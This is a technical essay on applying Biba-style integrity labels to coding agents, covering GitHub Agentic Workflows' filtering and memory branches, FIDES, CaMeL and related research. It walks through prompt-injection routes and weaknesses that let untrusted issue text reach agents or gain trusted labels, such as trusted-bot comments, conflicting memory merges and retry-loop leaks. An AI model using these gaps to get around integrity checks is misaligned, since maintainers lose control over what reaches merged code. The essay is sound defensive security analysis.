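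### The case that Biba's model fits

Open-source projects already work in a way that resembles a low-water mark followed by endorsement. An outsider copies the repository to their own account (a fork), changes the copy freely, and opens a pull request. A maintainer then decides whether to merge the changes.

Under Biba's subject low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything but becomes untrusted after reading untrusted text. A project could apply this rule only to agents. Maintainers read strangers' issues all day and keep the right to merge, so projects already apply to them something like Biba's ring policy, under which reading untrusted text doesn't lower a subject's integrity level. Treating the two differently is reasonable because the ring policy depends on trusting subjects to judge what they read, and a maintainer may have earned that trust while a language model has not.

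The second premise, that low-level subjects write only to low-level places, mostly holds. Outsiders write to forks, and an agent such as Copilot writes to its own branch. However, this confinement comes from account permissions and doesn't depend on what a run has read, so even a run that has seen only merged files is kept on a separate branch. The current workflow treats every run as if its integrity level had already dropped, and labels would make it possible to tell the runs apart. The premise also covers only writes to the repository, while commands that an agent runs may change other things.

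Third, code rises to a higher integrity level only through an authorised act, such as a merge. LOMAC has a small counterpart in `lup`, a program administrators use to copy a downloaded file to the high level, presumably after checking it. But `lup` works only because Fraser exempted it from the rule. Under Biba's theorem, nothing derived from the issue can ever reach the merged level, and every merge of an outsider's work is a counterexample. The low-water mark describes what happens up to the pull request, but Clark and Wilson's model describes the merge better.

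### The case that it doesn't

One objection is that useful work starts from untrusted text, as in the archive example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest while they work. This objection defeats strict integrity but is much weaker against the subject low-water mark, which lets the agent read the report and limits only where the result can go. However, nearly every run on a busy public project may still end at none, and a reviewer learns very little from a label that almost every patch carries. How serious this is depends on how much of an agent's work begins with a maintainer's own request and stays within the project's merged files.

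The second objection is that levels based on authorship ignore content. A stranger's correct one-word repair gets the level "none", while a maintainer who copies the stranger's proposal into a new comment raises it to "approved" without having checked it. Ignoring content is partly deliberate, because an attacker controls the content and could use it to fool a rule that judged it, while the account that posted a comment is harder to fake. But no rule about reading and writing can close the gap left by copied proposals, because the text passed through a person.

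A scale based on authors ignores a patch's content, so it also ignores what the patch changes. Biba's original scheme is better in this respect because it set a user's level by trustworthiness but an object's level by the harm that sabotaging it could cause. On the repository scale, a spelling guide and the path check both have the level "merged". A project can fix this by requiring a higher level for changes to the path check than for changes to the guide.

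The third objection, that endorsement becomes routine instead of exceptional, is the most damaging. Clark and Wilson raised it against Biba in 1987. Under his rules, only a security officer or a specially trusted program can turn raw input into trusted data. Businesses enter data constantly, and Clark and Wilson argued that such a common operation should not depend on a mechanism outside the model. In a repository, every outside contribution and every patch that an agent writes from a public issue would need endorsement.

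Many projects already review every change before merging it, so endorsement adds no work for them. But the label then changes nothing if patches labelled `merged` and `none` get the same review from the same people. The low-water mark improves on the ordinary pull request only where the project treats a low label differently, such as by requiring a second reviewer or by keeping untrusted text from the agent altogether, as the Biba-style rules in GitHub's Agentic Workflows can do. The improvement also depends on reviewers examining a low-labelled patch closely enough to justify raising its label.

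## Biba-style rules in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside a repository, either on a schedule or in response to events such as a new issue. A maintainer writes each workflow as a text file with settings at the top, and a compiler turns it into a job for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running scripts. In 2026 GitHub added a filter on what these agents may read and separated the memory they keep between runs into integrity levels. Both features follow rules close to Biba's strict integrity.

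The design assumes that an agent will try to do things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent runs in an isolated container and can read from GitHub but not write to it. To open a pull request or post a comment, it files a request. After the agent exits, other software checks the requests against the workflow's settings and carries out those that pass. For example, the settings might allow three pull requests per run and nothing else. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs, and uses integrity filtering separately to limit what the agent can see.

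### Rules on sets of tags

The agent's requests for GitHub content pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. Every item and agent has a secrecy label and an integrity label, each of which is a set of tags. Secrecy tags record which private repository the data came from, and integrity tags record how much that data can be trusted. GitHub takes the scheme from decentralized information flow control (DIFC), an established method of tracking data through a computer system.

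Let $\mathrm{sec}(\cdot)$ and $\mathrm{int}(\cdot)$ be the two sets of tags. Agent $a$ may read item $r$ only if

$$\mathrm{sec}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{sec}(a) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{int}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{int}(r),$$

and may write to $r$ only if

$$\mathrm{sec}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{sec}(r) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{int}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{int}(a).$$

The two conditions on $\mathrm{int}$ are Biba's "no read down" and "no write up", with subsets in place of levels.

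The four levels fit this scheme if each item also carries the tags of every level below its own. This is an inference, but GitHub describes the levels as cumulative, and its logs from March 2026 are consistent with this. Every item the filter removed carried the tag for none, and some also carried the tag for unapproved. If the agent in the archive-extraction example may read only items at approved or above, its own set is {none, unapproved, approved}, and the filter lets through any item whose tags include all three.

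| Item | Integrity tags | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the main branch | none, unapproved, approved, merged | Yes |
| Maintainer's comment | none, unapproved, approved | Yes |
| Outsider's issue | none | No |

The agent learns that a maintainer has reproduced a bug, but not what the bug is. Strict integrity had the same effect in theory. For the agent to fix the bug, a maintainer has to raise the issue's integrity level or run the workflow at a lower one.

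Tags can also name a repository along with a level, which a four-step scale can't do. One of GitHub's examples is `approved:myorg/web-app`. Approval in one project therefore need not count in another.

The workflow's author uses the `min-integrity` setting to choose the lowest level the agent may read, and that level stays fixed for the whole run. If the author leaves the setting out, GitHub applies `approved` to public repositories and no filter to private ones. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, recommends `approved` or `merged` for workflows that change code, `unapproved` for triage (sorting and labelling new issues), and `none` for spam detection, which has to see everything.

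The write rule restricts less than the read rule. In the settings documented in GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, the check on the server that receives safe outputs compares only secrecy tags. These settings imply that a workflow at integrity level none can open a pull request if its author has allowed pull requests. Consistent with this, GitHub advises authors to make sure that nobody applies such a workflow's output without review. On GitHub itself, "no write up" depends on the author choosing sensible outputs for the workflow's integrity level.

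When GitHub introduced the filter, it tracked private data but did not stop that data from leaking. Secrecy has had more attention since then. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, includes a default restriction that keeps workflows in private repositories from sending data to public destinations. A workflow's author can switch the restriction off unless the workflow is compiled in strict mode.

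### The guard and the monitor

Guards and a reference monitor apply the rules. Each guard labels data from one source. The GitHub guard uses the arguments of a tool call and the metadata in the response to determine, for instance, that a review comment came from a collaborator, and it returns a set of tags. The reference monitor compares those tags with the agent's. It treats each tag as a string without interpreting it, so it doesn't connect `approved:myorg/web-app` with GitHub accounts. The package documentation on pkg.go.dev, a public index of Go software, confirms that guards only label data and the monitor makes the decisions.

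Separating the guards from the monitor makes the system easy to extend. To cover the issue tracker Jira, GitHub would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged. The separation also keeps the monitor, which enforces the policy, small enough to check thoroughly. But the monitor cannot detect a wrong label, so the filter is only as reliable as the guard's classification of who is trusted.

When an item falls below the minimum integrity level, the gateway removes it and returns the rest without telling the agent that anything is missing. The gateway logs each removal with the author's name and the reason. A similar filter covers setup scripts that query GitHub before the agent starts, but it checks only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, not the list of blocked users. If a maintainer has blocked a colleague's hijacked account, a setup script could presumably still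 fetch that account's comments with the approved label and pass them to the agent.

### How an item gets its level

An item's starting level depends on its author and on whether the project has accepted it.

| Level | What starts there |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests in public repositories that don't come from a fork; everything in private repositories; items by trusted bots |
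| unapproved | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Items by accounts with no history in the project |

Maintainers can then override the starting level $b$. Leaving reactions aside, the gateway applies the first rule that matches:

$$
\text{level} =
\begin{cases}
\text{blocked} & \text{if the author is on the blocked list} \\
\text{none} & \text{if the item has a refusal label} \\
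\max(b, \text{approved}) & \text{if the author is on the trusted list} \\
\max(b, \text{approved}) & \text{if the item has an approval label} \\
b & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

"Label" in the second and fourth rules means the coloured tags that GitHub users attach to issues and pull requests. There is also a fifth level, blocked, which is below none and which no agent can read. Maintainers can switch on a feature that lets them raise or lower an item's level with emoji reactions. If reactions conflict, disapproval takes precedence and the system hides the item. An override can raise an item to approved but never to merged, so a workflow that reads only merged material reads no outside text until someone merges it.

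### Memory that persists between runs

Agents can also save files for later runs. A triage agent might keep a list of known duplicates to avoid finding them again every morning. Before March 2026, these files were stored in a single folder with no record of who had influenced them. An agent that had read a stranger's issue could leave a note there, and a later run that should have seen only trusted material would read it. The filter on GitHub content didn't cover the note because it was a local file.

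GitHub solved this with Git itself. The memory folder is now a small repository with four branches, named merged, approved, unapproved and none. Before the agent starts, a script checks out the branch that matches the workflow's `min-integrity` setting, or none if there isn't one. It then merges in every higher branch, so a run can read notes saved at its own level or above:

| Level at which a note was saved | Run at merged reads it? | Run at approved reads it? | Run at unapproved reads it? | Run at none reads it? |
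|---|---|---|---|---|
| merged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| approved | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| unapproved | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| none | No | No | No | Yes |

The agent works with ordinary files and needs no information about the branches. When it stops, even after a failure, a second script commits the agent's changes to the run's own branch.

Suppose the archive-extraction project has a spam-detection workflow that runs at `none`. Its agent reads the outsider's issue and saves a note that the path check rejects valid archives and should be loosened. The script commits the note to the `none` branch. The next day, a bug-fixing workflow starts at `approved`. Its script checks out the `approved` branch and merges in the `merged` branch. It doesn't merge in the `none` branch, so the note is not in the folder and the agent cannot read it. A run at `unapproved` would miss the note too, and only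 another run at `none` would find it.

Information can also move from higher integrity levels to lower ones. If the repair agent saves a note that the path check blocks real attacks, the next run at `none` receives it. If that note and one saved at `none` change the same lines of the same file, the script keeps the version from the higher-integrity branch.

That rule has a flaw when three branches conflict. GitHub specifies that the script merges the highest branch first and resolves each conflict in favor of the incoming branch, so the last branch merged overrides the others. In a run at none, a note from unapproved could therefore replace one from approved. This follows from how Git merges files, and GitHub intends the opposite. The flaw cannot raise text above its own level, so it does not affect the repair agent.

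GitHub's specification wrongly describes the old weakness as a violation of Bell–LaPadula, the standard model of military secrecy. Bell–LaPadula forbids reading data from a higher secrecy level and writing data to a lower one, but it allows a low-level program to write upwards, since that reveals nothing. Biba's model forbids a less trusted run to write where a more trusted run reads. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), which announced the branches, also gets the direction of the rule wrong. It states that a run at unapproved can no longer read what a run at merged has written, but under the specification, the script merges that data into the unapproved run's folder.

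The branches separate integrity levels, but runs at the same level share a branch. Text that an attacker plants through one run at the `none` level therefore remains visible to every later run at that level, according to a security finding on the project's GitHub tracker. GitHub Actions keeps a saved memory for seven days, according to GitHub's *Cache Memory*, but every run saves a fresh copy, so the planted text can presumably outlast that limit for as long as the workflow keeps running. GitHub also acknowledges that anyone who takes over the machine running the job could alter the branches directly.

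### Where the labels are too high

Everything in a private repository starts at approved because, as GitHub puts it, "only collaborators can access them". But the text can still come from outsiders. A support worker may paste a customer's email into an issue, or a crash reporter may open issues that contain whatever the user typed. A run with a minimum of approved would treat both as trusted text. This risk is inferred from the rule, and GitHub reports no attack of this kind. The risk will be small if a project's members write all the text in its issues and large if they use the repository for customer support.

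Text written by agents is a bigger problem for coding projects. GitHub has a built-in list of trusted bots whose items start at approved. The list includes Copilot and Dependabot, a bot that updates dependencies, and the maintenance guide also names `github-actions`, the account that workflows normally post under. The level depends on the account, regardless of what the agent has read. If Copilot reads the outsider's archive issue and comments that the path check can safely be loosened, a second agent with a minimum of approved will see the comment but not the issue it came from. The outsider's proposal has then gone from none to approved without anyone reviewing it.

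The same thing happens to Copilot's patch. Copilot pushes to a branch in the project's own repository, so its pull request doesn't come from a fork and would start at `approved` even if Copilot were not on the list. Under the minimum rule, the archive patch is at `none`, two levels lower.

Memory branches prevent a spam-detection agent at the none integrity level from passing a note to the repair agent through memory. But if the workflow's author allows the agent to comment, it could post the note on an issue, where the account name would make it approved. This is inferred from the published rules, and none of GitHub's documents reports a case. Safe outputs reduce the risk, because a workflow that isn't allowed to comment can't raise the integrity level of text this way. Projects can add names to the list of trusted bots, but the documented setting doesn't remove any. The available remedies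 are to block a bot entirely or to put a refusal label on its pull requests, which lowers them to none.

The filter also covers only GitHub content so far. A workflow may let its agent visit certain websites, but no guard assigns labels to those pages. If an agent with a minimum integrity level of merged takes notes on an untrusted web page, the script will commit the notes to the merged branch, because the level comes from the setting rather than from what the agent read. Under Biba's low-water mark, the run's level would have dropped to none.

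The specification is inconsistent about memory saved under the old system. In one place, GitHub writes that this memory can never match the new search keys, so the first run after an upgrade starts empty. According to the weekly update, this is because nobody knows where the old data came from. Elsewhere, the specification keeps a final, very general search key solely to find old memory, and requires the script to import any such files to the merged branch. The script then creates the other three branches from the same commit, so every run at every integrity level would see the old files.

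If that general key works as written, notes of unknown origin get the highest label, although the minimum rule would give them the lowest. The seven-day limit restricts this risk to memory saved shortly before an upgrade. A cautious project could delete its old memory before upgrading.

The same key may weaken another safeguard. GitHub adds a short code to each memory's name, computed from the workflow's minimum level, permitted repositories and blocked users, so that changing any of these settings makes the run ignore old memory. A key that matches every memory would bring the old memory back. The code also leaves out the list of trusted users. If a maintainer removes someone from that list because their posts turned out to be malicious, the notes that agents took from those posts stay in the approved branch. Blocking the person instead would change the code.

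### What the filter costs

GitHub runs Agentic Workflows on the project's own public repository and publishes automated counts of what the filter removes. The *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for 19 March lists 1,543 removals in 52 runs, far more than an agent that saw only a few issues would have produced.

| Workflow | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Triage Issues | 616 | 40% |
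| AI Moderator | 615 | 40% |
| Sub-Issue Closer | 100 | 6% |
| Daily Documentation Updater | 73 | 5% |
| All others | 139 | 9% |

Almost three quarters of the removals came from one tool that lists issues. The gateway counts an item every time it removes it, so these aren't 1,543 different issues. The two busiest workflows called the listing tool 20 to 25 times per run, and each call could remove the same issues again. The report doesn't explain the repeated calls. The agents may have kept looking for issues they had reason to expect, since they got no notice that the lists were incomplete.

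The GitHub report of the same title for 1 April shows the pattern continuing across runs. It lists 439 removals in 13 runs, 174 of them on 31 March and 265 on 1 April. Auto-Triage Issues had 235 of the removals, and the Issue Triage Agent workflow had 80. Two community issues appeared in nearly every run of Auto-Triage Issues and of the Issue Monster workflow.

Such workflows run on a schedule and request the open issues each time. The filter hides issues from strangers, so the agent cannot label or close them, and they are still open at the next run. The agent has no record of a failure because nothing appeared to fail. The report predicted that the backlog would keep growing until someone dealt with it.

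GitHub (2026) later recorded 940 removals on 6 April alone, against a usual level of about 67 a day, and most came from a workflow that reports on the health of the organisation. GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) for 18 May gives a total of only 33 for the week. That fall is hard to trust, because all 33 removals were on 17 and 18 May, yet GitHub had already reported 19 for 13 May, which is in the same week. The reports evidently miss some of the logs, so they are a better guide to which workflows the filter blocks than to how often it blocks them. An agent also writes the reports, which is a reason to treat their explanations and advice with more caution than their counts.

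Some of that advice would undo the protection. The March report suggests giving the two busiest workflows blanket permission to read lists of issues, which would show them the text that the filter removes. The maintenance guide recommends running triage at `unapproved` and restricting its outputs, which is safer but would have let through only 210 of the 1,543 removed items. The other 1,333, or 86 per cent, were at `none`, and a triage agent can see those only if it also runs at `none`.

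Running triage at none is reasonable if the agent can only apply labels from a fixed list, but the list needs care. One of GitHub's sample policies counts `triaged` as an approval label, and the gateway checks whether an item has the label, apparently regardless of who applied it. A triage agent allowed to apply `triaged` could then raise a stranger's issue to approved after reading the stranger's text.

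## Working out the label of a patch

GitHub's filter takes a patch's level from the account that pushed it, which is why Copilot's archive patch would start at `approved`. A more accurate label has to come from what the run read. The minimum rule turns those inputs into a label, but a system still has to decide whether to count everything in the prompt, only the pieces the model opened, or only the pieces that affected the result. Counting fewer inputs leaves more patches with a high label, but also makes it easier for a tainted patch to get one by mistake.

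### One label for the whole context

Copilot CLI, the terminal version of GitHub's agent, has an experimental feature that keeps one label for the whole context. The `FIDES_IFC` flag turns it on. Microsoft, which built the feature with GitHub, says the program updates the label whenever a tool returns a result and attaches it to each tool call the model requests. A file edit would therefore carry the context's label at that moment. The prototype enforces policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's server and doesn't yet support other servers.

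The label is a JSON object. Each entry gives one part of a tool call or result an integrity value and a confidentiality value. An entry covers everything nested inside the part it names, and a part without an entry takes its label from its contents. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to post a message to a Teams channel. The request as a whole is untrusted and public, while the message text is trusted and only two named users may read it. The format could hold a separate label for each file in a patch, but GitHub's server so far supplies one label per result.

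*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a similar "current label" for programs that call language models. After a program fetches a page from an outside site, its label lists that site as an influence. If the program then tries to write to a place that only the user may influence, it stops with an error.

This method needs no theory of how a model uses its prompt. As long as every input arrives with the right label, the result can be too low but never too high. Its weakness is label creep, the tendency of labels to sink until nearly everything counts as untrusted. If a run reads $n$ items, and each has an independent chance $p$ of being untrusted, the chance that the run stays clean is

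$$(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad (1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

A run that reads 20 items, each with a 5 per cent chance of being untrusted, stays clean about 36 per cent of the time.

| Items read | 1% untrusted | 5% untrusted | 20% untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

In real runs, unlike in this model, untrusted items cluster. One run may open an issue with thirty comments from strangers while another opens none. For the same overall share of untrusted items, clustering leaves more runs clean. Longer runs are less likely to stay clean. Under the model, a run that reads 200 items stays clean only 13 per cent of the time, even if just one item in a hundred is untrusted.

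On a public repository the prototype does worse than any row of the table, because GitHub's server marks the repository's own files as untrusted. In the formula $p$ is then 1, and every run is tainted as soon as it opens a file. The archive-extraction run would be tainted at the first of its twelve main-branch files, and a run that a maintainer started to correct a spelling mistake would get the same label. The four-level scale avoids this problem because it labels merged files as merged whether or not the repository is public.

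### Labels on separate pieces

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, keeps the planning model's context trusted by hiding untrusted text from the model. When a tool returns a result, the program gives the model the parts that would leave the context's label unchanged. It stores each of the other parts in a variable with its own label and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and the program then fills in the hidden content. A trusted call can therefore contain an untrusted argument.

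Some tasks require reading the hidden text. For these, FIDES sends the variable to a second model that has no tools and stores the answer in another variable. The planning model can also open a variable, but this taints the context as usual, and FIDES then falls back on the single context label. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a version of this design, with an assistant that triages GitHub issues as an example.

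In the archive run, the planning model would receive the maintainer's request, the twelve files and a variable that contains the issue. If it calls the second model to write the repair, the code comes back in a variable at level none. The planning model can insert that code into the right file without reading it, but the patch is still at level none because the outsider's words influenced it.

FIDES has a narrower channel for such cases, which Costa and colleagues call constrained inspection. The planning model sends the second model a question that must be answered with yes or no, or with one item from a fixed list. The label then records the answer's type as well as its trust level. An untrusted yes or no carries at most one bit of the outsider's influence, and a policy may allow it where it would block free text.

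Suppose the planning model requests two answers: which of the twelve files the issue concerns, and whether the rejected file names contain two dots in a row. There are $12 \times 2 = 24$ possible pairs of answers, or about 4.6 bits. The planning model then writes the repair itself from merged files. A hostile outsider could steer it to any of 24 tasks, but could not supply a line of code or a persuasive argument. If the project accepts the two answers as harmless, the patch can keep a high label.

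Even a yes-or-no answer can do great harm if the question is "Should the check accept paths outside the folder?" The protection therefore depends on which questions the planning model asks and how many, because twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers. Accepting an answer because of its type is in effect an automatic endorsement. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that an auditor looking at a particular run cannot tell whether an accepted value was the harmless kind the policy intended or an attack of the same type. They also point out that the tests of FIDES never used this option, so its success against attacks doesn't show that typed answers are safe.

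Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, apply the same idea to whole conversations instead of variables. They show that once an agent has read untrusted data, no further reading can restore its permissions. Their agent can open a temporary copy of its conversation to read the untrusted text, which lowers only the copy's label. The copy may return only a value from a closed set, so the original conversation keeps its label. On two benchmarks, OWASP's AgentThreatBench and a set of business tasks called Bench-Corp, the agent completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded trials. They acknowledge that a hijacked copy can still pick a false value from the permitted set.

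### Labels by estimated influence

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a model often ignores much of its prompt. Their method looks for the inputs that influenced an answer, discards the rest and has the model answer again from the smaller set. If $S$ is the set of inputs kept, the new output $y'$ gets the label

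$$I(y') = \min_{x \in S} I(x),$$

which can be higher than the minimum over everything in the prompt, and never lower. Siddiqui and colleagues' 2025 journal version compares two ways of finding the influential inputs with a baseline in which a model predicts the label by introspection. In tests with an agent, the method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases.

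Regenerating the answer matters because the prompt that produces the final version then no longer contains the discarded text. A system that only removed inputs from the list afterwards would rely solely on its estimate of which inputs had influenced the answer.

The archive repair is one of two example runs. In the other, a maintainer asks the agent to rename a function. While working on this, the agent lists the open issues and reads the outsider's report, which it doesn't need for the task.

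| Method | Archive repair | Renaming a function |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the context | none | none |
| Hidden variables | none, unless the project accepts typed answers | merged, if the agent never opens the issue |
| Estimated influence | none | merged, if the method discards the issue |

Both finer methods keep label creep from needlessly lowering the integrity label of patches like the second one. They still give a low label to a patch that actually depends on a stranger's report.

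Other researchers want to replace the yes-or-no decision about influence with a quantity. *GIF* (2026) slightly perturbs the model's internal representation of each stretch of input and measures how much the output probabilities change. A small change counts as little influence, and a policy can intervene above some threshold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests similar "fuzzy labels" but calls the spread of labels through a language model an open problem.

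### Whether influence on code can be measured

A threshold works better for leaks than for code. A summary that reveals little of a secret usually does little harm, but a single character can break a path check. An issue that changes only that character can therefore make the code unsafe while having hardly any influence by most measures of text.

Testing for influence by removing the untrusted source seems more direct. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the log of a finished run. It first looks for untrusted content in the run's actions, including content that the model has paraphrased. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the untrusted source and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the same action. On the researchers' own set of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of the real influences, and 92.1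 per cent of the influences it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES, although FIDES was designed to block actions during a run rather than to identify influences afterwards.

Those figures are good enough for an investigator but weak for a gate, because an attacker can look for wording that falls among the missed 6.5 per cent. A test that removes one source at a time can also miss influence that comes from two sources at once. If two strangers, or one stranger with two accounts, post issues with the same proposal to loosen the path check, removing either issue leaves the patch unchanged because the agent still has the other, so the test would clear both.

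Chance is a further difficulty, since a model given the same prompt twice may write two different patches. A difference between one run with the issue and one run without it proves little. Suppose the issue raises the chance of a faulty check from 10 to 20 per cent. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

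$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.1^2} \approx 204,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The project would have to pay for about 400 runs to label one patch. Even then it would have learned the issue's average effect over many possible patches, and not whether the issue shaped this one.

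Researchers can measure influence on code when they control the surroundings and can repeat the task. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. One set had 96 tasks, in which the agent wrote a new web application next to finished applications that it didn't need. The other set had 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed the code at the site of a known memory fault and asked the agent to rewrite it, while similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure.

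Insecure neighbouring code reduced the share of correct and secure web applications by 3.4 per cent on average, compared with no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4 per cent. Every agent did worse with insecure code around it. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for the memory tasks. Telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened the effect, and security warnings weakened it but did not remove it.

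This matters for labels because none of the influence came from untrusted text. When an agent copies a flawed pattern from the main branch, the minimum rule correctly labels its patch merged. If a reviewer once accepts a loosened path check, its label rises to merged, and later agents may copy it without reading the outsider's issue. Their patches will then have high labels too. An influence-based method would correctly identify the flawed file as the important input but would still give the patch the same high label.

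Sun and colleagues also asked the agents about the vulnerable code they had written. Asked to explain it, the agents attributed their choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5 per cent of cases. Asked to review it, they found the vulnerability in 69.9 per cent. The explanations can help a reviewer find the source of a fault, but they leave too many cases unexplained to determine a label. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels between cooperating agents, sensibly allows a model's explanation to serve as evidence but never to clear a taint.

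### Choices that leave no words behind

Untrusted text can decide what an agent does without any of its words reaching the code. A program that tracks only copied data will miss this, and so will one that tracks choices carelessly. Garby and colleagues demonstrate the problem in CaMeL, a system in which a trusted model writes a small program and labels follow the data as the program runs. Their example leaks a bank balance, but the same pattern works for integrity:

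1. Set `quiet` to true and `loosen` to true.
2. If the issue asks for a looser check, set `quiet` to false.
3. If `quiet` is true, set `loosen` to false.
4. If `loosen` is true, edit the path check.

| Step | Issue asks for a looser check | Issue does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both true, at merged | both true, at merged |
| 2 | `quiet` becomes false, at none | no change |
| 3 | skipped, so `loosen` stays true, at merged | `loosen` becomes false, at merged |
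| 4 | the program edits the check | the program leaves the check alone |

The value of `loosen` depends entirely on the issue, yet its label is merged in both columns. The tracker lowered the label of the variable that changed in step 2. In step 3 the program changed nothing, and a tracker that follows only the code that runs cannot label an assignment that was skipped.

The remedy is to lower the label of everything that either branch could have changed, which requires seeing both branches in advance. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) have the planning model write a complete plan in a restricted language before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan's data and branches. The system doesn't tell the planner why a plan failed, so the planner can't keep revising it until a version passes. This addresses another fault that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, whose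 tracker ran inside an ordinary retry loop that it did not track. Each attempt revealed one bit, whether the policy had blocked it, and enough attempts could reveal a whole secret.

When a coding agent works in the usual loop, nobody can list the branches, because the model makes its choices inside its network. The single context label handles this without analysis. Everything the model does after reading the issue carries the lower label, including what it decides not to do. If the issue describes the extraction test as obsolete and the agent skips it for that reason, no line in the patch can be traced back to the issue, so only a label on the whole patch records the influence.

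Garby and colleagues offer their own language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label, and they have a machine-checked proof that the labels are sound. The property they prove is called noninterference. Roughly, if $t$ is the trusted input and $u$ and $u'$ are any two untrusted inputs, then an output $y$ labelled trusted must satisfy

$$\Pr[y \mid t, u] = \Pr[y \mid t, u'],$$

leaving aside whether the program finishes. Whatever the outsider writes, the probability of each trusted output stays the same.

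A repair based on a bug report cannot meet this condition, because without the report the agent would have had nothing to repair. So no tracking method, however fine-grained, can give the archive patch a high label and keep the guarantee. The patch's label has to be raised by endorsement, which LLMbda provides as an explicit step that an auditor can find in the program.

The same condition exposes a gap in influence-based labels. The method chooses which inputs to keep after looking at all of them, so the untrusted text may affect the choice. For example, an issue might lead the method to discard the project's security guidelines as irrelevant. The agent would then write the patch again without the issue or the guidelines, and the label would be merged.

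### What each method costs

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks such as handling email, booking travel and paying bills. It contains no programming tasks, so the figures can be used to compare the methods but not to predict how they would perform on patches. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and recorded the percentage of tasks completed with no attack under way.

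| Tasks | No label checks | One context label | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Both methods stopped every attack once the checks were on. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the single context label, and 16 more with a stronger reasoning model. The exception was travel tasks, where the policy lets many tools run after the agent has read untrusted data, and the planning model had trouble using variables. The researchers marked the fields that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, which helps the defence, because a real project has to guess where an attack will come from.

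Tighter tracking tends to reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. SPA's completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent when Girrens and Wang turned on flow control. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's rate on the banking tasks halved with its checks enabled. Their own agent matched CaMeL's unchecked rate and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. For influence-based labels, Costa and colleagues describe the answers regenerated by Siddiqui's method as comparable in usefulness to answers from the full prompt. The figure of 85 per cent counts labels and can't be converted into completed tasks or saved interruptions.

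Many of the banking failures came from tasks in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. Repairing a bug from a stranger's report has the same structure. A software project should still lose less work than these figures suggest, because the benchmark counts a blocked action as a failure, while a project can let the agent finish its patch and decide at the merge whether to accept it.

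An agent can continue a task after an action is blocked if a person can approve the action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how often each method would have to ask for approval. Their agent asked before every consequential action when it had no labels, but only when an action broke the policy when it had them. The table below gives the total interruptions for the tasks that the agent completed on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the last column gives the share of all tasks that it completed without asking anyone.

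| Method | Interruptions | Completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One context label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Even the crude context label cut interruptions by a third without reducing the number of tasks completed overall. Prudentia, the researchers' own design, builds on FIDES. It shows the planning model the labels and policies, requires it to justify opening a variable, and lets it ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each later action. If an email lists ten jobs, the person answers one question instead of ten. How much hidden variables help depends on the model. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 interruptions and Prudentia 19.2.

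These counts exclude failed tasks and are based on the person approving every request. On a second benchmark, in which agents used imitations of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no interruptions. The agents only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which they could do without reading what strangers had written. An agent that fixes reported bugs can rarely avoid reading such text.

### When the record itself goes wrong

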